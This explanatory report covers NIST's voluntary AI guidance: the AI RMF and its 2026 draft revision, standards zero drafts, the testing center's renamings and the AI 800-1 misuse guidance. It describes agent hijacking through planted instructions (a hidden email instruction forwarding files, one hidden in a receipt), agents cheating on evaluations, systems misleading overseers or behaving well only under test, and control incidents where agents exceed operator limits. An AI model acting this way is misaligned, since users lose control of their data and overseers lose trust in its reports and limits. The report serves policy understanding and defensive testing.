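# NIST's voluntary AI standards and safety testing

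## What NIST is and how voluntary AI standards are made

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Much of its work has little to do with artificial intelligence (AI). It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their results, accredits testing laboratories and maintains a national database of software vulnerabilities. In AI, it writes guidance on managing risk and publishes methods for testing systems. It also houses the federal center that tests the most advanced models. The center tests American companies' models by agreement with those companies.

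NIST has no general power to regulate AI. It cannot order a company to follow its guidance, demand a model for testing or keep a product off the market. Congress and the President give NIST its instructions, which bind the agency but not the companies it advises. For its AI measurement work, NIST cites the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, an executive order of January 2025 and America's AI Action Plan, the White House policy document of July 2025. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) counted more than 25 of the plan's over 90 actions as naming the agency. An administration can therefore change what NIST measures and what its guidance covers without writing rules for companies.

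### Guidance, standards, rules and certificates

Some documents called "standards" are more binding than others. A voluntary standard is an agreed way of doing or measuring something that no law requires anyone to follow. Experts usually write these standards in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They work by consensus, which makes the process rigorous and, as NIST puts it, "sometimes lengthy". NIST uses a simpler process for its own guidance. Its staff write a draft, the public comments on it, and NIST decides what to change.

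| Kind of document | Who produces it | Who has to follow it | What follows from falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance | NIST staff, after public comment | Nobody, unless a law, contract or court adopts it | Nothing from NIST |
| Consensus standard | Experts in a standards body such as ISO or IEC | Nobody, on the same condition | The organization cannot truthfully claim to conform |
| Regulation | A public authority with legal power to make rules | Everyone within its scope | Fines, orders or other penalties |
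| Certification | An independent body that checks a product or process against a standard | Those who want the certificate, or whose customers insist on it | No certificate |

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but if a legislature writes it into a statute or a government buyer puts it into a contract, ignoring it has legal consequences. The leading example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide to AI risk that NIST published in January 2023.

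### One document on its way to becoming a standard

In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are complete proposals for standards. NIST prepares each draft with public input and then hands it to a standards body, whose members would otherwise start from scratch. Dunietz calls the project "pre-standardization" work in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. NIST is still writing a zero draft on how developers should describe their models and datasets to the public.

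NIST started the pilot because people who need AI standards complained that the standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them. Bringing in more people normally slows a committee down, so NIST chose to gather a wide range of opinion first, outside the committee, through written comments and listening sessions.

It proposed four topics and, after hearing from the public, chose documentation and testing. For documentation, NIST next released its *Extended Outline* (2025), which proposed a direction and structure without the full text. The comment period ran from 12 September to 17 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology policy. In its response, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy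 & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports.

The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026 and did not take up that request. It defines a model as only its architecture (the design of the network) and its parameters (the numbers set during training). The definition excludes a filter that screens a chatbot's answers for dangerous content, even though users never use the model without it. The draft limits the definition on the grounds that practice in documenting whole systems is too immature to standardize, and it invites reviewers to suggest a workable boundary. This gap matters for safety because a developer could fill in every field of the template and leave the public knowing little about the safeguards around the model.

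The draft contains a good deal of mandatory-sounding language, but none of it creates a legal duty. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. ISO and IEC use the same conventions, and NIST adopted them so that the text could enter their system with little rewriting. An organization has to meet the "shall" requirements only if it chooses to claim conformity, because skipping one would make the claim false. NIST does not police these claims, so a customer, a competitor or a regulator with its own powers would have to challenge a false one.

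The comment period for the full draft closed on 16 September 2026, and all comments become part of the public record. NIST asked commenters to disclose whether they used an AI assistant to write their comments. The next revision may be the final one. NIST will then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI has to propose the text as a new project, and SC 42 has to accept it. After that, the committees control the text. NIST expects to be "just one voice among many" in them and has no plans to maintain the document itself.

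The first full draft came sixteen months after the announcement, and the formal consensus process had not yet begun. The second zero draft, on testing, was still an outline at the end of July 2026. Whether the pilot saves time overall will depend on how much SC 42 rewrites. At a May 2026 conference covered in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Dunietz said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older systems that make predictions from data, and companies were already deploying agents.

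### The vocabulary of testing

An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as sending an email or running a program, to reach a goal. Agents can work for hours without supervision, writing and debugging code or shopping for goods, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as more capable ones appear.

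Testers often begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems that a script marks right or wrong. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models, but a score reflects performance only on the tasks in the set. A pre-deployment test takes place before a model's public release, when the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. NIST's center also tests models after release.

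NIST calls all such checking test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. It covers both whether a system meets its design requirements and whether it is good enough for its intended use, which are easy to confuse. A program that summarizes medical notes might meet every requirement for length and speed and still be unfit for a hospital because it tends to omit patients' allergies. The planned zero draft on TEVV will give organizations a general way to set objectives and plan tests, but it will not prescribe particular methods.

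### The testing center and its three names

The center that tests frontier models began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes its original job as understanding and defining the risks inherent in AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. He explained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised to keep commercial AI secure to national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found the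 two positions somewhat contradictory.

The statement gave CAISI six tasks:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
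- assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems are in use and how the international competition stands;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave);
- coordinate testing with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology.

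Testing and guidance remain from the institute's earlier job, but their subject has narrowed from the risks of AI in general to security. The tasks of tracking foreign competitors and opposing foreign regulation have little to do with safety in the older sense. Commentators disagreed about how much the change mattered. In a second piece a month later, Carvao (2025) said the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement MacKenzie published for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

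The center's technical work partly supports Carson. In January 2025, before the change, the center published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. In March 2026 it was still building on those experiments and using the results to compare American models with Chinese ones. Carvao's reading fits the mandate better, and the mandate determines what the staff can study next.

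The third name came from a government-wide change of vocabulary. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The President's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, and in the meantime the order uses the legal definition of AI unchanged. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so it includes spam filters. Researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" only for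 a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds.

CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's CAISSI page matches the June 2025 list except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Because neither the center's job nor the technology changed, this report uses "CAISI" and "AI" below for the whole period.

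### Who else at NIST works on AI

The Information Technology Laboratory is the older home of AI work at NIST. It develops ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy and runs evaluation programs, including one on telling synthetic images and text from real ones. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced that its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure would carry out two efforts under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

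The AI Consortium brings outside organizations into NIST's research on how to measure AI. More than 280 joined when it started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name and reorganized the work into six task groups. One group helps with the zero draft on TEVV, and another, which NIST is restarting, deals with chemical and biological security. Membership does not imply NIST's approval. The *AI Consortium FAQs* require members to use fixed wording when they describe their role in public, including the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

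CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and security research so that agents from different makers can work together safely. A related request for information on agent security had received about 400 submissions by late March.

CAISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, through which government bodies from ten members, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, compare methods of testing AI. The center founded the network in November 2024, when it was still the Safety Institute. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the network's list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests.

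### How much of alignment the vocabulary covers

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. The word does not appear in any of CAISI's six tasks, but one of the Action Plan's instructions to NIST uses it to mean how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. NIST's own terms are "trustworthiness", "security" and "demonstrable risks", and each overlaps with alignment to a different extent.

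Trustworthiness is the broadest term. In the AI RMF it includes qualities such as reliability, safety and fairness, so it covers everyday failures, where a system does its job badly or treats people unequally. Security covers cases where an outsider takes control of the system. For example, a hidden instruction in an email could make an agent act against its user's intent by forwarding the user's files to a stranger. CAISI's hijacking tests measure how easily that happens.

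The "demonstrable risks" in the mandate are mostly risks of misuse, which is a separate problem. A model that helps a malicious user design a chemical weapon is doing what that user wants. A test for this kind of risk measures what the model can do and whether its safeguards work, but it gives little information about what the model would do if nobody were trying to misuse it.

That leaves out what many alignment researchers worry about most, which is that a system with no attacker or malicious user involved might work towards something nobody asked for, mislead the people overseeing it, or behave well only while being tested. CAISI has published related research on agents that cheat in evaluations to get a higher score. Its mandate also mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

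The word "demonstrable" is reasonable because an agency that cannot compel anyone can persuade only with evidence, and a result that others can reproduce is harder to dismiss than a forecast. The drawback is that some failures may appear only in models more capable than today's, or only when a model does not recognize that it is being tested, and those are hard to demonstrate before they do damage. The mandate does not exclude such failures, since it lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons only as examples. In October 2026 NIST moved toward addressing them with guidance on what it calls control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches the limits its operator set.

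## The AI Risk Management Framework and its 2026 revision

Congress called for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST held three public workshops and published a concept paper and two drafts before releasing version 1.0 in January 2023. The 42-page document is for any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any industry. It describes what an organization should know about its AI systems and what it should have in place to manage them. It leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept.

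On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft of version 2.0 of the framework for public comment. Version 1.0 remains the latest finished version until NIST completes 2.0.

### Risk and risk tolerance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The consequences can be good or bad, and they can affect individuals, groups, organizations, society or the environment. NIST gives no formula for combining probability and size, but many organizations multiply them.

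Suppose an online retailer has an AI agent that handles a million customer conversations a year and wrongly pays a $40 refund in one of every 500. Those mistakes cost about $80,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that fraudsters will find a wording that makes the agent refund anything, and will take $1 million before anyone notices. The expected loss from fraud is $20,000 a year. By expected loss, the everyday mistakes are the bigger risk, but a small retailer could absorb them and might not survive the fraud. Its decision therefore depends on which losses it is prepared to accept.

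NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Laws, regulators or professional rules may already set one, which organizations should follow. If they don't, NIST advises organizations to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. It also concedes that in some settings nobody may yet know how to specify a tolerance, and that a risk framework may not be much use there.

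The framework comes closest to setting a limit in its guidance that, when a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should cease safely until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk include cases where severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present". This language is stronger than most summaries of the framework suggest. Read literally, it would apply to a developer who believes its next model could help someone cause mass deaths. But NIST does not define "catastrophic" or "sufficiently", and it leaves the judgment to the developer.

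NIST acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure. Experts have not agreed on reliable metrics. Existing metrics can oversimplify or be gamed, and laboratory results may not hold in real use. A supplier may not disclose how it measured the risks of a component it sells. NIST adds that failing to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is high or low.

### What makes a system trustworthy

The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

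- valid and reliable, so that it does its intended job and keeps doing it
- safe for people, property and the environment
- secure against attack, and resilient when something unexpected happens
- accountable and transparent, so that outsiders can see what it did and who answers for it
- explainable and interpretable, so that users can make sense of its results
- protective of people's privacy
- fair, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

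Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics, because a system that does not work as intended cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. Accountability and transparency affect all the others, since outsiders can hardly judge the safety or fairness of a system they cannot inspect.

Some of the terms have similar meanings. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the result means for the user. For example, if an AI agent denies a customer a refund, a log of the refusal provides transparency. An account of how the agent weighed the order date and the return policy makes the decision explainable. Telling the customer that the return period ended on Tuesday makes it interpretable.

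Fairness also requires more than avoiding statistical bias. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but that people with disabilities cannot use.

The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can also affect fairness. Analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but NIST says that how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. It asks organizations to make that choice openly and justify it. It also leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgment.

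Alignment is not on the list. The section on safety comes closest. It recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behavior, which would help with a misaligned agent if people noticed the departure in time.

### The four functions

The second half of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, divides risk management into four functions. Each function has categories, which are broad outcomes, and each category has narrower subcategories. Measure 2.7, which concerns security, is the seventh subcategory in the second category of the Measure function.

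| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and responds when something goes wrong | 4 | 13 |
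| Total | | 19 | 72 |

Govern applies to the whole organization and runs through the other three functions. NIST expects most users to start there, go on to Map, and then take up Measure or Manage, returning to each as the system and its uses change, but it does not require that order. NIST says the Core is not a checklist, and an organization may pick the subcategories that suit its needs and resources. A companion website, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests practical steps for each part of the Core.

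The subcategories vary in size and difficulty. An organization can meet Map 1.3 by writing down its mission and its goals for AI, while Measure 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system is safe. Thirteen of the 22 subcategories under Measure belong to the category Measure 2, which covers the characteristics of trustworthy AI roughly one at a time.

### A refund agent, from Govern to Manage

In this example, the online retailer has not yet launched its agent. The agent runs on another company's language model, reads customers' messages and order records, and can pay refunds without human approval. The figures below are invented, but the subcategories are NIST's.

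Under Govern, the retailer adds the agent to its inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) and works out which consumer protection and payment laws apply (Govern 1.1). It makes clear which employees are responsible for the agent's risks (Govern 2.1), and its executives take responsibility for the decision to deploy (Govern 2.3). It separates the decisions the agent may make alone from those that need a person (Govern 3.2). Because the model comes from a supplier, the retailer also needs a policy on third-party risks (Govern 6.1) and, if it considers the model high-risk, a plan for when the model fails (Govern 6.2), such as sending every request to human staff.

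Under Map, the retailer describes who will use the agent and for what (Map 1.1). It limits the agent to orders from the past 60 days (Map 3.3) and notes that the agent cannot tell whether a photograph of a broken vase is genuine (Map 2.2). Any refund above $200 will need staff approval (Map 3.5). The retailer estimates how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it would do, including to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses (Map 5.1).

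Then the organization has to determine and document its risk tolerance (Map 1.5). It decides that the agent may wrongly pay out on up to 2% of requests. Map 1.5 doesn't provide a figure or a method for choosing one.

Under Measure, the retailer chooses metrics for its most serious risks first and records the risks it cannot measure (Measure 1.1). It runs the agent on 2,000 realistic requests (Measure 2.3), and the agent wrongly pays 24 of them, or 1.2%. NIST recommends reporting uncertainty along with results, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.8%. Testers also hide an instruction in an uploaded receipt to see whether the agent obeys it (Measure 2.7), and they check whether it refuses customers more often when they write in imperfect English (Measure 2.11). At least one person who did not build the agent helps assess it (Measure 1.3).

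Measure 2.6 calls on the organization to show that the system is safe, that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that the system can fail safely. The agent passes on wrongful payments, because its test result of 1.2% is below the 2% tolerance.

Under Manage, the retailer decides whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1). It can mitigate each important risk (for example, by lowering the $200 limit), transfer it (by buying insurance), avoid it (by taking away the agent's power to pay refunds) or accept it (Manage 1.3). It documents the risk that remains for customers (Manage 1.4) and makes someone responsible for switching the agent off if it doesn't work as intended (Manage 2.4). After launch, it monitors the agent and gives customers a way to appeal (Manage 4.1). When the agent makes mistakes, the retailer tells the people affected (Manage 4.3).

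If a competitor tests the same agent and gets the same 1.2%, but has set its tolerance at 0.5%, it has to fix the agent or hold it back. Both companies have followed the framework, even though only the first retailer launches.

The first retailer could even have chosen 2% after seeing the test result. NIST allows users to perform the functions in any order and expects tolerances to change over time. Dated records would reveal this, but the framework doesn't require the retailer to show them to an outsider.

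The definition of tolerance refers to the organization's readiness to bear risk, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses bears the loss personally. Measure 1.3 recommends consulting affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the company that creates the risk also decides whether to consult the people who would be harmed.

### Can an organization comply on paper?

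The main criticism of the framework is that, without thresholds, an organization can satisfy it with paperwork. The wording partly supports this. Of the 72 subcategories, 37 call for documentation, including 15 of the 18 under Map, and none sets a numerical limit. A company could therefore complete all of this documentation and still release a poor system.

Other subcategories are harder to fake. A company that has no working way to turn off its agent has not achieved Manage 2.4, even if it has documented one, and Measure 2.3 requires evidence from conditions similar to actual use. The framework's weakness is that nobody has to check whether a company has met these subcategories. NIST does not inspect users of the framework, and Measure 1.3 accepts either independent assessors or company experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

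NIST deliberately made the framework flexible. An appendix to its *AI RMF 1.0* lists the attributes that guided the work, including that the framework should be voluntary, "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and applicable to any AI technology. No single error rate could suit that range of uses, since being wrong one time in ten is a small annoyance in film recommendations but dangerous in drug dosing. NIST also observes that a model for compressing video may need no human oversight. A small firm may also lack the staff to do what a large one can.

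NIST has a second argument against numerical limits. Where experts disagree about how to measure a risk, a limit would look more exact than it was, and companies would have a reason to pick the test that gave them the best score.

Regulators who know an industry are also better placed to say what is acceptable in it. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI in areas such as payments and customer service. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers permitted uses, human controls and testing, and sorts systems into risk tiers. A bank with a refund agent would therefore have more guidance than the retailer, although the OCC calls its tiers "illustrative".

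These are good arguments against a universal number but much weaker ones against procedural rules. NIST could have recommended that organizations fix their tolerance before testing, give reasons for any later change and show both to an outside reviewer, without choosing a number for anyone. Those steps would have made it much harder for the retailer to hide that it chose a convenient tolerance after seeing the test result.

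The case for flexibility is also weakest for frontier models. Much of the harm from a serious failure could fall on people who never dealt with the developer, and a general-purpose model does not belong to any one industry whose regulator could decide how much risk is acceptable. The framework places few demands on careless developers, although it gives careful ones a sensible way to organize their work.

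How often users complete the paperwork and do nothing more is an empirical question. In 2023 NIST deferred evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy, and encouraged users to assess the benefits themselves in the meantime.

### Profiles and the generative AI risks

NIST makes the framework more specific mainly through profiles, which adapt its functions and subcategories to particular settings. A use-case profile might cover hiring or fair housing, while a cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share.

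An organization can also write two profiles for itself, one describing its current practice and one its target, for which NIST prescribes no template. If the retailer's staff never review the agent's refunds today and the target is to review a sample each week, comparing the profiles shows that the retailer needs to add and budget for that weekly review.

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is NIST's profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. People usually call it the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1 because it shares its main title with the framework itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to write the profile, which remained available after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

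| Risk in the profile | What it means |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaking personal data, or correctly inferring it |
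| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, or outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, distrusting it without cause or becoming emotionally attached |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale, including deliberate disinformation |
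| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying protected works or exposing trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has vetted properly |

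The profile then links these risks to the framework through suggested actions, which fill about 35 pages. An organization that contributed to the document says there are more than 200. Each action's ID includes the number of the framework subcategory it supports. For example, the first action under Govern 1.1 is GV-1.1-001, which is to align an organization's use of generative AI with laws on matters such as privacy and copyright.

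The profile makes several of the framework's general instructions more concrete for the refund agent. Measure 2.7 calls for evaluating security, and the profile describes indirect prompt injection, the hijacking attack that the retailer's testers tried with the receipt. The profile also explains that the agent might invent a refund policy because language models predict likely text, and a likely sentence about refunds can be false.

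The profile's coverage is uneven because the public working group that advised NIST concentrated on four subjects: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before deployment, and disclosing incidents. Most of the suggested actions deal with these. The profile helps a company know what to look for, but it sets no general tolerance for any of the 12 risks, so the company still has to decide what is acceptable.

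NIST also limited the list to risks for which evidence already existed in 2024, leaving out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. This kept the document close to what organizations could test at the time, but parts of it are now out of date. The entry on weapons cites studies in which language models gave little more help than a search engine with planning a biological attack. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier and are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. None of the 12 risks covers control incidents, which NIST did not address until its October 2026 guidance.

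On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a planned profile with a narrower scope, trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile will point operators towards specific practices. Operators of similar facilities face similar hazards, so they are more likely to agree on what is acceptable than users of generative AI as a whole are.

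### The 2025 instruction to remove three subjects

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". A notice at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* web page repeats the instruction and says a revision is in progress.

Of the three subjects, version 1.0 names only diversity, equity, and inclusion. Govern 3 prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework, though Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. The Generative AI Profile covers misinformation and cites an estimate that the carbon emissions from training one large language model can match those of 300 return flights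 from New York to San Francisco. The instruction names the framework but not the profile, so its scope depends on how NIST interprets it.

The Action Plan presents the change as a free speech issue. On this view, a government agency should not encourage companies to build systems that police lawful opinion, and "misinformation" is a risky label because officials can apply it to claims that are disputed or later prove true. The framework's voluntary status only partly answers this concern, since laws and contracts can adopt its wording. Supporters can also argue that diversity and climate are contested political subjects, and that a measurement agency will keep more of its authority if it sticks to whether systems work.

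The argument against the instruction is that the words refer to failures people can observe. The profile mentions a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread widely in 2023 and caused a brief drop in the stock market. The government can recognize that as a risk without ruling on anyone's opinions. NIST also gives a practical reason for diverse teams, which is that people with different backgrounds notice different problems. A team of fluent English speakers might never think to test the refund agent on customers who write English badly. Energy use is easier to measure than most of what the framework covers.

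Another objection is procedural. NIST said it would update the framework by consensus, through an open process, but the White House settled part of the outcome before that process began. Congress had ordered the framework and President Biden had ordered the profile, but those orders assigned NIST subjects to write about, while the 2025 instruction specified what to leave out.

The free-speech argument is stronger when "misinformation" means disputed opinion than when it means forged evidence or impersonation. NIST could keep forged evidence and impersonation as risks under another name. The revision could also have little effect on testing for bias, because Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, does not mention diversity, equity and inclusion, and discrimination law applies to companies whatever NIST writes.

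Careless deletion could do more damage. Govern 3 has two subcategories, and the second, Govern 3.2, is about defining people's roles in overseeing AI systems. If NIST removed the whole category because of its title, the framework would lose one of its main provisions on human oversight. The instruction has little bearing on the most extreme risks, since none of the three subjects concerns weapons or loss of control over AI.

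### The draft of version 2.0

NIST (2026) announced the draft on 9 December as the successor to version 1.0 and asked for public comment. It is titled the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, in keeping with the September order on the government's vocabulary.

The revision keeps the framework's four main headings, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which still appear in the circular diagram published with the announcement. An organization that arranged its policies under them therefore has no reason to start again. The diagram does not show what happens to the 19 categories and 72 subcategories below those headings in version 1.0.

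The version number suggests that NIST did more than delete a few terms. Under the rules in version 1.0, the first digit changes only for a major revision, and a minor one would have produced version 1.1. The draft also came early, since NIST had planned a formal review by 2028.

Comparing the two risk lists takes care because version 1.0 has no numbered list. It has the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the 12 named risks come from the Generative AI Profile. The effect of the 2025 instruction should be easiest to see in what happens to Govern 3, Map 1.2 and Measure 2.12. The passages to compare for the dispute about thresholds are Map 1.5, where the organization sets its own risk tolerance, and Measure 2.6, where it tests the system against that tolerance. NIST could recommend in either passage that organizations set the tolerance before testing, and still keep its flexible approach.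 It can still add this recommendation or change any other part of the draft after reading the comments.

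## How AI developers use NIST's guidance

The AI RMF is for any organization that uses AI, from a retailer to a frontier laboratory. NIST has also written narrower guidance for the companies that build the most powerful models. The main document, NIST AI 800-1, deals with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. It is more specific than the AI RMF about what a developer should test and record, but it is still a draft, and NIST last revised it almost two years ago.

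### What AI 800-1 covers

The current text is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which CAISI wrote when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

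The guidance covers only harm that a person intends, although the definition mentions models that evade human control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers control incidents separately. NIST wrote it with two federal security agencies, the NSA and CISA.

AI 800-1 also counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If criminals carry out 40 attacks a year with existing tools and would carry out 44 with the new model, the marginal risk is four attacks a year. This is fair to the developer, who did not cause the first 40. But the existing tools include earlier AI models, so the baseline rises with each release. If five models in a row each raise the number of attacks by 10%, each increase looks small, but together they raise the total by 61%. Developers could see this trend by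 also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date, but CAISI does not include that step in its recommendations for assessing marginal risk.

### Seven objectives and twenty practices

The draft groups 20 practices under seven objectives. Each practice has recommendations and a list of records that could show whether the developer carried it out.

| Objective | What the developer should do | Example of a record |
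|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Predict what the model will be able to do, who might misuse it and how much harm could follow | A risk assessment for each kind of misuse |
| 2. Plan | Decide which safeguards each dangerous capability calls for | Steps to take if the safeguards prove inadequate |
| 3. Protect | Keep outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing the model, where theft would add to the risk | A summary of security measures |
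| 4. Measure | Test the model's capabilities and try to defeat its safeguards | Test methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them |
| 5. Mitigate | Add safeguards, estimate the risk that remains and decide how to release the model | The reasons for judging that risk acceptable |
| 6. Monitor | Look for misuse after release and respond to it | A policy for outsiders who report flaws |
| 7. Disclose | Publish regular reports and share verified cases of misuse | A public transparency report |

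A company planning a model that it expects to be good at finding software flaws would start with evidence from similar models already in use, which CAISI calls proxy models. Before training, it would write threat profiles. Each names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model could help with and the resulting harm. A criminal gang might have to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, break into a hospital's network and collect a ransom. The model could help a great deal with writing the code but hardly at all with collecting the ransom. A foreign government might use the same capability to spy, so the company would write a separate profile for it.

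The company then decides what it will do if the model turns out as expected. It might plan to offer the most capable version only to vetted security firms. That plan fails if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. CAISI is unusually firm that a company whose plan depends on keeping the weights secret should develop the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

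For testing, CAISI recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to slower, more realistic tests. Testers should try to get the best performance they can from the model by rewording prompts, giving it tools or training it further. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect a lack of effort by the testers, and a determined attacker may get better performance from the model.

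The company also needs a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. CAISI recommends choosing people who are independent of the developer, can do the task and have no incentive to fail. The company should compare the team's time and resources with a real attacker's. If the team has two weeks and the gang could spend a year, the company can make up some of the difference by breaking the task into parts or giving the team more access to the model than the gang would have.

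Before release, the company estimates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. CAISI suggests leaving a margin of safety, which should be wider when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. If the company cannot manage the risk adequately, it should consider changing or delaying the release. It can also release the model in stages, starting with an online service that it can monitor and withdraw, because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

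After release, the company looks for misuse and practices responding to it. CAISI recommends that the company promise not to sue or suspend outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and pay them rewards for the flaws they find.

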